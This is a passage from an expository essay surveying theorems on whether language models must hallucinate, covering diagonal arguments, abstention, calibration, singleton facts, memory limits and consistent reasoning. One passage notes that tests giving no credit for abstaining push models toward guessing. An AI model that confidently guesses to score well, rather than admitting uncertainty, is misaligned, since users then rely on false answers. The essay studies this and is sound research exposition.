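The main weakness of this argument is that the proof defines the correct answer according to what the model will say. Xu and colleagues give an example involving rankings. Suppose a model has learned how some songs rank against each other, and someone asks it which of two new songs ranks higher. The proof defines the correct order as the opposite of whatever the model answers. Both orders are consistent with what the model has learned, so it has no way of knowing which is correct. A real ranking doesn't depend on the model's answer in this way. The theorem shows that no training method succeeds in every conceivable world, but users only need one that succeeds in the actual world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* acknowledges that the proof assumes a true function defined outside the set of models. The dispute is about whether the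 truths people ask about fit that assumption.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if a program can list all the candidate worlds, and the truth in each is computable, some model can learn any one of them perfectly from finitely many examples. The model can adopt the earliest candidate on the list that fits every example so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with an example, and once the model has discarded them all, it makes no more errors. But nobody can tell from the examples when this has happened, since the next example might conflict with the current candidate.

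Another objection is that people's questions are limited in length, so there are only finitely many of them. For any finite set of questions there is a finite table of correct answers, and a program can look them up. This is true even of halting questions about programs up to a given length, although no single program can produce the right table for every length. The limits of computability therefore don't force a system to err on the questions people can actually ask. But the table isn't a practical solution, because there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and someone would have to know the answer to every string that is a question. The objection therefore doesn't provide a way to build a system that gets those questions right.

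Another objection, mentioned earlier, is that the theorem treats "I don't know" as an error. Xu and colleagues respond that a model can refuse as many questions as it likes, but once it answers one that its training examples didn't include, it will hallucinate in some formal world. This is correct but doesn't prove much, because by the same measure anyone who predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow is hallucinating in a conceivable world where it doesn't.

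Xu and colleagues used a more sensible standard in one of their own experiments. They showed five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, a disguised ordering of binary numbers, asked about numbers that weren't in the examples, and counted a model as successful if it answered "unknown" every time. All five failed, often answering "unknown" when a pair was given in one order and giving a definite answer when it was reversed.

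Two further experiments are poor evidence for the theorem. Xu and colleagues asked the models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model with a limited running time must fail at some length. But every model had failed by length 7, where the full list has only 128 strings. None of the five models passed a test that asked for the fifth character of a 256-character string, a task that Xu and colleagues say some models can learn to do without error. A few lines of code can do both tasks. The models failed because of how they were built and trained, and more recent models may well do better.

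Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover a model that consults a database, a search engine or a calculator, because the model then gets information about the world from sources other than training examples. The halting argument still applies to models that use these tools.

Their theorem therefore means that a model that learns only from examples can't be fully correct in every conceivable world. Such a model can still meet the standard of no false answers by abstaining. The theorem also doesn't rule out bounded error, because it doesn't cover how often the wrong answers come up.

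### Infinitely many errors that hardly anyone meets

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply on how often errors occur, since an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask about the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A system that fails on every number above 20 fails on infinitely many inputs, but the chance that a user asks about one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

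Suzuki and colleagues accept the negative theorem and prove a stronger version, with a single world in which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute the truth in such a world, because that program would itself be a model without errors.) They then prove that even there, and for any probability distribution over questions, there is a training method that can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes. The result has three conditions:

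- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the system will meet in use.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

To know in advance how many examples are enough, one must also know something about how rare long questions are.

The training method in the proof is a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer. Given a stored question, it repeats the answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. This works because very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set will include nearly all the questions that are likely to come up.

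The number of examples it needs is enormous. Suppose that the alphabet has a symbols, that ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and that no more than a share ε/2 of questions are longer than n characters. Then the error rate will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of examples m satisfies

m > (2K/ε) ln(K/ε), where K = aⁿ⁺¹.

For an alphabet of 27 symbols, questions of up to 20 characters and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, fewer by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

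Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the subject. With too few examples, there is always some world and some distribution of questions for which the expected error rate is at least a half. They don't infer that practical systems need so much data, since real language has patterns that a model can exploit. They attribute any hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the data or the algorithm, not to the diagonal argument.

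Suzuki and colleagues are right about that, and their result shows that the diagonal argument can't rule out bounded error. But they don't show that anyone can achieve a low error rate with reasonable resources. Their conditions also describe a closed world, as Bowen Xu points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). If users start asking different questions, or the true answers change, the guarantee no longer holds. It also gives little protection against someone who deliberately looks for inputs that make the system fail, because such a person doesn't draw questions from the usual distribution. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether rare errors matter depends on the field. They compare such errors to the very improbable events that engineers routinely ignore in data compression.

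If we treat Rote Memorizer's empty string as "I don't know", it never gives a false answer, even after a single training example, because all the answers it has stored are acceptable. More examples only increase its coverage. So for a system that can abstain, the important question is how much it can cover without making mistakes.

### The price of never being wrong

Imamura considers a system that responds to each question with Yes, No or Abstain. The system is sound if none of its definite answers is false, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to all of them. Imamura's theorem establishes how far a sound system's coverage can extend, and it depends on the idea of inseparable sets.

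A program separates two non-overlapping sets, A and B, if it always finishes, answers Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B. It may give any answer for anything outside both sets. If no program separates them, A and B are computably inseparable.

The best-known example comes from formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof, stated precisely enough for a program to check whether a proof is valid. A sentence is provable if the theory contains a proof of it, and refutable if the theory contains a proof of its negation. A theory is consistent if no sentence is both. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication has sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.

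One might expect only these undecided sentences to cause difficulty, so that a system could safely answer all the others. It can't, and the proof resembles the one for the halting problem:

1. Let F be a program that takes any sentence and always finishes with Yes (provable), No (refutable) or Abstain.
2. Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves allows us to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "F answers No to G".
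3. If F answers No, the theory contains a proof of G, which simply goes through F's computation step by step. G is therefore provable, and the answer No is false.
4. If F answers Yes, a similar proof shows that F did not answer No. G is therefore refutable, and the answer Yes is false.
5. If F abstains, it again did not answer No, so G is refutable. The correct answer was No, but F failed to give it.

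F can remain sound only by abstaining, even though the question has a correct answer that the theory proves. Adding the answer by hand produces a new program with a new sentence G, so a sound system must abstain on infinitely many sentences that the theory settles.

Imamura's theorem applies the same reasoning to every computably inseparable pair of sets, showing that no program that always finishes can be sound and also cover both sets. The theorem is compatible with a standard of no false answers, but it limits how much coverage the standard can also require. For example, no system can meet a requirement never to be wrong and to answer every question that arithmetic settles. The theorem doesn't rule out bounded error, because a system that gives a few false answers isn't sound.

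The theorem doesn't specify what share of questions a sound system has to leave unanswered, and that share need not be large. Imamura doesn't estimate error rates in practice. A program can go through all possible proofs in order, answering Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a refutation. With unlimited time, it correctly answers every sentence the theory settles. On an undecided sentence it runs forever, and a user waiting for an answer can't tell whether one will come. If the program abstains after a fixed time, it always finishes and remains sound, and a longer time limit can increase its coverage but never reduce it. Imamura also shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a program with unlimited time can't be sound and cover both. Whether human mathematicians can do better than such programs is a separate dispute.

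The limit doesn't exist for decidable theories, which are those where some program can work out, for every sentence, whether it is provable. Imamura gives Presburger arithmetic and the theory of real closed fields as examples. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication, so it can express that every number is even or odd but not that there are infinitely many primes. The theory of real closed fields covers the elementary algebra of the real numbers, including whether a given polynomial equation has a solution. Full correctness is possible in principle in these areas, though Imamura points out that this doesn't establish whether any particular language model will achieve it.

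Computing a correct answer may also take far too long. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which language models are prone to hallucinate, because any method needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for the hardest statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. This bound has been proven. Their similar warning about Boolean satisfiability, a kind of logic puzzle, depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A system given a very hard Presburger question and a deadline must either guess or abstain, even though a correct method exists.

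## Can a system known never to err reason as well as people do?

A system that never gives a false answer must abstain on some questions that have correct answers. This would be easier to accept if people got stuck on the same questions, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that they don't. The 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces the words "safe" and "artificial general intelligence" with more modest ones. It defines three properties:

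- *Accuracy*: the system never makes a false claim. It answers each problem correctly or abstains.
- *Trust*: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- *Human-level reasoning*: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

A system is accurate in this sense if it never gives a false answer. Trust depends on what people believe about the system, so they may distrust an accurate system or trust an inaccurate one. By the theorem, a system can have at most two of the three properties of accuracy, trust and the ability to reason as well as people do.

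### A program that does the opposite

The main proof concerns a system, A, that examines computer programs. A program is well-behaved if it stops on every input. For any program, A answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program, G, that works as follows:

1. G runs A on G's own text.
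2. If A answers "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop, and if A answered "not well-behaved", G would stop, so either answer would be false. An accurate A therefore has to abstain, and when it does, G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that G is well-behaved, but A can't give that answer.

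Panigrahy and Sharan use the same trick as in the halting problem and Imamura's theorem, but add a person who can give the answer the system doesn't give.

In this simple case the person doesn't need to trust A, since they can run G and watch it stop. The full proof removes that shortcut and also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. In that proof, G takes a program P and a step-by-step record of a run of A on P. If the record contains an invalid step or doesn't end with A approving P, G stops. Otherwise G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output.

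If A is accurate, every program it approves stops, so G always stops too. If some possible run of A approved G, then G, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A has no chance of approving G. This time nobody can check that G always stops by running it, because it has infinitely many possible inputs, and the proof that it stops on all of them relies on A's accuracy.

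Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, since deciding whether some sequence of moves reaches a goal can amount to deciding whether a program finishes. They also extend it to checking whether a program ever enters a state labelled harmful, provided that A itself always finishes and never enters such a state.

Another version involves a time limit. Suppose a program queries A about whether the program itself will still be running after T steps. If A outputs "yes", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A can't output "yes" until roughly T steps have passed, because an earlier "yes" would make the program stop within the limit. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program runs for more than T steps, even if T is a trillion.

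### Does calibration help?

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that always finish and need only be calibrated. They use an unusually strict kind of calibration, in which the probability that A answers "halts" on a given program must be within 0.25 of the program's own probability of halting.

Their new program runs A on itself many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half. It loops forever if p seems to be above one half and stops if p seems to be below.

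| Probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | It can be |

A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts", although a person can prove that the program halts at least 99% of the time.

Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement. It is averaged over many claims, so a system could be badly wrong about this one program and still meet it.

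### How much does the theorem prove?

The human proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is faulty and approves the simple version of G, then G loops forever, even though everyone who trusts A has a "proof" that it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on theory, testing or both. But someone who trusts A only because it has given a million correct answers has good evidence that G stops, not the provably correct solution that the definition requires.

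The system, A, could also follow the person's reasoning and correctly derive "if I never err, G stops". But it can't add the premise that it never errs and conclude that G stops, because it would then approve G and make the premise false. The person's advantage is being able to assume that A never errs, which A can't safely assume about itself.

Other machines have this advantage too. Let B be a system that answers "well-behaved" for G and copies A's answer to everything else. If A is accurate, so is B, and anyone who trusts A has the same reason to trust B. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that B will have a troublesome program of its own, and so will any improvement on B. They are right that each accurate system has some problem it can't solve, but it doesn't follow that there is one of these problems that no accurate system can solve. Two systems can each solve the problem built to defeat the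 other.

People face the same limit. Suppose a logician, Ann, never states a falsehood, and a machine reads a form she fills in. If she writes "this machine will stop", it runs forever, and if she writes anything else or leaves the form blank, it stops. Ann can't truthfully write the sentence, but a colleague who trusts her can say that the machine will stop. Ann would therefore fail the definition of human-level reasoning, because it compares a single system with whichever person is best placed to solve each problem. No individual could meet that standard. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and say they aren't arguing that it is strictly superior.

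The definition also disqualifies a system for one failure, however many successes it has. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly general system couldn't solve certain positions that most players could solve easily, they argue, it would lack some part of human thinking. But an easy chess position is easy for nearly everyone, whereas G is designed specifically to defeat A. G would hardly matter under a definition like Majumdar's, which lets a system fall short on a small share of tasks.

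Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that refer back to the system may become plausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. For example, a company might use an AI to review software that calls the same AI. Even then, the AI would only occasionally have to answer "don't know" to stay accurate, and a person or another system could then do the review.

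### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Any consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the theory". That sentence is unprovable in the theory and therefore true. Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to such a theory, so for every machine there is a truth that it can't produce but that we can see.

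Lucas thought that he could repeat his argument against any machine that anyone proposed, including one with the missing sentence added to its axioms.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version based on what people know about their own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary. Suppose a formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must then be sound too, so I can know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, so F doesn't capture all my reasoning. Penrose went on to argue that consciousness depends on quantum processes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

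The standard reply is that the argument requires us to know that the theory is consistent, and for an arbitrary theory we have no way of finding out. The Gödel sentence is true only if the theory is consistent, so we have to know that the theory is consistent before we can know that the sentence is true. Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* traces this reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960.

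Raatikainen shows that anyone who could always recognise whether a theory is consistent could also settle every claim that all whole numbers have some property a program can check. One such claim is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding a true claim of this kind as an axiom to a weak theory of arithmetic leaves the theory consistent. Adding a false one makes it inconsistent, because the theory can already prove that some number is a counterexample. There is no reason to think that people can settle every such claim.

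Lucas also had to assume that people are consistent. He admitted that they contradict themselves, but called their contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", which people correct when they notice them. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that, even if a formal system describes the human mind, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. Whiteley applied the same kind of argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, it may well be true, and other people can say so. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley complained that Lucas was trying to settle a serious question with "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

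Lucas claimed that people can outdo any consistent machine. The standard reply is that his argument needs an unstated premise, that people know the machine is consistent. This reply does not defeat Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, because the theorem states its premise openly. The theorem is only that people can solve a problem that an accurate system cannot if they already assume that the system is accurate. It does not imply anything about whether the mind is a machine.

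The reply still limits where the theorem applies, because someone must have good grounds for the assumption. Raatikainen points out that confidence in consistency comes in degrees. Mathematicians are almost certain that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, a little less sure about standard set theory, and even less sure as they add stronger axioms about infinity. A program that answers only when it has found a proof in ordinary arithmetic deserves great trust. No comparable argument exists for today's general-purpose language models, which give false answers and so aren't accurate.

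### The same question in other words

A person who can work out which of two people is taller should get the same answer however the question is worded. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call this consistent reasoning and regard it as essential to AGI. They prove that for certain collections of problems, a system that accepts every equivalent phrasing and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. If each of these problems comes in only one phrasing, there is a system that never gives a wrong answer. They call this contrast the consistent reasoning paradox.

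In one of their examples, a patient, Jen, needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose how long to use each so that the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to two seconds is equally good.

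The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rates. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues represent a number with a computer program. Given a whole number n, the program returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that number. Many programs describe the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… are two ways of writing one number, and each program gives a different phrasing of the same problem.

A simplified version of the argument sets a₂ at 1/2 and builds a misleading description of a₁:

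1. The program for a₁ contains a copy of the AI and runs it on this very question.
2. Until the AI answers, the program returns 1/2 as its approximation.
3. If the AI's plan uses the first treatment for a second or more, the program makes a₁ very slightly less than 1/2. Otherwise it makes a₁ very slightly more.

The change is small enough to agree with every approximation the program has already given. The correct plan uses only the second treatment in the first case and only the first treatment in the other, so the AI's durations are wrong by about a second in both cases. If the AI never answers, a₁ is exactly 1/2, but the AI has broken the rule that it must always answer.

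A system can avoid this trap if each problem has only one phrasing. Suppose the two rates are equal in only one problem in the collection. The system stores that problem's phrasing and a correct answer. For anything else, it computes both rates more and more precisely until it can tell which is larger. If someone rephrased the stored problem, the system would run forever, but it wouldn't give a wrong answer.

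Bastounis and colleagues prove that the problems in the paradox are strictly easier than the halting problem. For each one, some program can find the answer. The difficulty is in handling every description of the same numbers.

Anyone with the AI's code can write a question that the AI gets wrong. In the programming language MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program. That could be extremely long for a language model, whose program includes billions of learned numbers, though Bastounis and colleagues argue that only the part that handles arithmetic counts. They also reject limiting the length of questions. A person with a scroll bar can find the last digit of a string of any length, so they think a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to as well.

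The theorem is less alarming than its name. Ordinary rewordings, such as "1 divided by 10" for 1/10, don't cause the problem, because a system can convert both to the same fraction. The errors in the example are large only if we measure them by how long the patient gets each treatment. When the two rates differ by a billionth, choosing the slower treatment adds about four billionths of a second, which a doctor would be right to ignore. Bastounis and colleagues also show that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solve one version of the dosage problem and fail another, but a chatbot can make such mistakes for much more ordinary reasons.

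### Knowing when to give up

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no second system used to check the answers can always detect these errors, even if it has access to a correct solution. One correct solution isn't always enough because some problems have several. If someone asks for a prime number and the checker is given only 7 as a correct answer, it can't determine from that alone whether 11 is wrong.

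Using randomness doesn't help either. If a randomised checker were right with probability above one half on every question in a set, someone could turn it into a checker that is always right on that set. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AGI can't be "almost sure" of its answers, but this applies only to a guarantee that covers every possible question. A system that answers 99% of the questions people ask correctly can reasonably be almost sure of a typical answer, so the result doesn't rule out a bounded error rate on those questions.

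Letting the system say "I don't know" does work. For the dosage problem, such a system takes a time limit along with the question and computes both rates to increasing precision. At precision n, each approximation is off by at most 2⁻ⁿ, so if the two approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, the system can prove which rate is larger. It can detect a difference of 0.001 between the rates by n = 12, and a difference of a billionth by n = 32. If the time runs out first, it answers "I don't know". If the rates are equal, it always gives that answer, however long the time limit.

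The "I don't know" function assigns 1 to each question that such a system will answer correctly given enough time, and 0 to each question to which it will always say "I don't know". The system can approximate this function from one side only. It starts with every question at 0 and permanently changes the value to 1 when it finds an answer. Questions that the system can compute in this one-sided way belong to a class that logicians call Σ₁.

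No program can compute the function outright for the dosage problem, because it would have to recognise when rates are equal however they are described. The system therefore can't tell in advance which questions it is unable to answer, so it has to try each one and give up after some limit.

Bastounis and colleagues say that today's chatbots lack such a function and won't be trustworthy until they compute one. Any system that never errs has one automatically, even a system that always says "I don't know". The difficulty is in computing one that leaves few questions unanswered.

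Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also warns against confusing this function with what engineers usually build, a language model that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Such a model relies on an estimate that can be wrong. Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to current models, since they don't reason consistently in the required sense, but still treats the function as an ideal to aim for.

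Both theorems have fairly modest practical implications for a general system in use. The system needs to be able to abstain and to stop working after a set time, and people should have something else check programs that depend on its verdicts. The theorems don't explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai, because nobody had designed the question to defeat the model and the answer takes no difficult computation.

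## Why does learning from finite data produce false statements?

Invented birthdays are more likely to have a statistical cause. A base model learns from a finite sample of what people write, and Kalai and colleagues prove that we should expect it to write some false statements even if everything in that sample is true.

### Recognising errors and writing them

The proof begins with a task called Is-It-Valid, which is easier than writing. A program labels plausible statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, which contains only valid statements. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

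Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Suppose that there are V valid statements and E errors. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and erroneous otherwise. The rate at which the same model writes errors then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The first correction, V/E, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold of 1/E and the share of real text above it.

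The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately:

- *An error labelled valid.* The model gives this error a probability above 1/E, so it writes the error at least that often. In the test, the same error comes up with a probability of only 1/(2E). The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they come up in the test.
- *A valid statement labelled erroneous.* Suppose that statements of this kind make up a share q of real text, and therefore q/2 of the test. A calibrated model also puts a share q of its output below the threshold. The valid statements there account for at most V/E of it, since each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of that output consists of errors.

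The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Consider a person whose birthday is missing from the training text, and suppose for now that the model can't answer "I don't know". The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so we label them all erroneous. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

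Spelling is at the other extreme. A good model can separate correct from incorrect spellings almost perfectly, so the bound is close to zero.

Some errors occur because a model is too simple for its task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it would make the same prediction if the sentence began with "He". It cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is right, and if both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for multiple-choice cases like this one, because their main bound gives no information about the error rate when there are as many valid answers as wrong ones.

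The main bound assumes that the training text is free of errors and that questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The bound holds for any architecture, but it is informative only if δ is small.

They argue that the first stage of training makes δ small. Suppose that 80% of real text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, and shrinking the others to compensate, would make the model fit its training text better. Training adjusts the model to make improvements of this sort. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with the argument, since the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and became less so after post-training. However, the theorem uses a slightly different property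 from multiple-choice calibration.

### Facts that appear once

The bound becomes more informative for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model these by choosing the correct answer to each question at random, independently of all the others, so knowing a million birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. Real birthdays nearly fit this model, though someone named Noel is probably more likely than most to have been born in December.

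The error rate then depends on how many of the questions that come up have no answer in the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. If we remove one statement, the other nine will still mention the same person unless the statement was about one of the obscure people. That exception applies to two of the ten statements, so we can estimate that the next birthday we read will belong to someone new about 20% of the time.

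The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training text. It estimates how often the model will face a question it has never seen answered. If such a question asks for a person's birthday, a base model will still give a date, because it has learned that text about people gives birthdays, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The resulting theorem applies to any training method. If N is the number of training examples and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

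error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 is there because each question has two valid answers, the true one and "I don't know". The next term allows for bad luck in the sample. Suppose that 20% of the examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong dates, there are 100 million examples and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then the error rate is at least

0.20 − 2/364 − 145.5/10,000 − 0 ≈ 0.18.

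The table shows how the guarantee changes with N if the other figures stay the same.

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

More data strengthens the guarantee by making the singleton rate a more dependable estimate, not by causing errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% on the figures for 100 million examples, so the bound can't be much higher. These rates are the share of all responses, including any abstentions, that are wrong.

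In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the original version of this result, which did not include questions or abstention. They assumed that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well. But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because almost nobody it names will have eaten that lunch on that day. To predict well, a model must treat such sentences as likely, and if it writes what it treats as likely, it will make them up. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated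 model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The same reasoning identifies errors that finite data does not explain. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references, because authors want people to find their publications and most titles therefore appear in many places. There is no statistical need for arithmetic errors either, since arithmetic follows rules. They warn that their theorem "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

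### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, so by their theorem it must be badly calibrated. It answers "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. Post-training can also make a model abstain more often, although tests that give no credit for abstaining push it back toward guessing.

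The counterexample disproves the claim that every language model must give false answers, but it shows very little about a general system, because it excludes nearly everything such a system is for. A much better example comes from slightly changing the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues describe, which memorises every answer in its training text and guesses when a question is new. With the figures used earlier, a model that abstained instead of guessing would answer about 80% of birthday questions, all correctly, and abstain from the rest. Its δ would rise to about 0.20, which cancels the guaranteed error rate. The singleton bound is therefore compatible with a system that never gives a false answer and still answers most questions, as long as users ask about the same people that the training text covers.

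That system can still only repeat what it has read. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that going any further causes hallucination. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that weren't in its training data. Still assuming that facts are rare and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, they prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if a thousand of a million unseen statements are true and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a model that asserts one of the million will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

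This argument doesn't apply to a calculator, which can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, because a rule distinguishes the correct sum from the others. Das and Srivastava's assumption excludes such rules. Their definition of a falsehood is also unusually broad. By their definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

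Besides recalling facts and applying rules, a general system has to work out which fact or rule a question calls for. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A system can avoid such mistakes by accepting only the exact wordings on a fixed list of questions, but one that accepts ordinary speech has to judge whether its answer is valid for what the user meant, which is the Is-It-Valid task again. It can abstain when it is unsure, but it will avoid false answers only if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

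### When memory runs short

Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and every title and year was wrong. A dissertation title probably appears in several places online, so limited memory may explain these errors better than the singleton bound does.

A doorman who can remember only the initials of the people on a long guest list will admit every guest, but also any stranger who shares a guest's initials. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that something similar is the best way for a model to use a memory that is too small.

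In their set-up, the facts are a random and very small fraction of all plausible statements. The model sees every fact in training, and anything else counts as false, which is the logician's closed world assumption. The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. For a large number of facts, the memory it needs per fact, in bits, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the confidences it gives to facts and those it gives to falsehoods. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the simplest case, where a system accepts every fact and a share f of the falsehoods, the formula reduces to

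memory per fact = log₂(1/f).

Suppose there are a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, and the system has 10 bits of memory per fact. Then f, the fraction of false statements it accepts, is 1/1,024. The system therefore accepts nearly a billion falsehoods, or about a thousand for every fact. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of falsehoods it accepts. An exact list of the facts would take about 21 bits per fact.

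Guo and Li then ask how a model should use its memory when it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. The best solution gives every fact the same high confidence, most falsehoods zero confidence, and the remaining falsehoods exactly the same confidence as the facts. Making the model abstain below some level of confidence can't remove these falsehoods without also removing the facts. In experiments, small networks trained on random strings showed this tendency, and so did larger language models that Guo and Li trained further on invented identity numbers and real book numbers.

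The theorem describes the best strategy for logarithmic loss. By a rough calculation, a different strategy could use the same 10 million bits to store a little under half of the facts exactly, with no falsehoods. Many users would prefer that system, but it does worse on logarithmic loss.

The exact list of a million facts would fit into three megabytes, so hardware doesn't explain the shortage either. Guo and Li suggest that training usually devotes parameters to grammar, reasoning and other regular knowledge rather than to random facts, because regular knowledge reduces the training loss more. A model that looks facts up in an outside store isn't subject to the limit.

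### Generating valid text without correction

Looking things up doesn't help a system produce valid statements that nobody has written before. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model this ability as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*, without assumptions about probabilities.

In this game, a language is an infinite set of strings, which we can think of as all the valid statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly chooses one of them and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string appears eventually. After each one, the learner must output a string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. Nobody tells the learner whether its output is valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs is valid.

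The following candidates use numbers in place of sentences:

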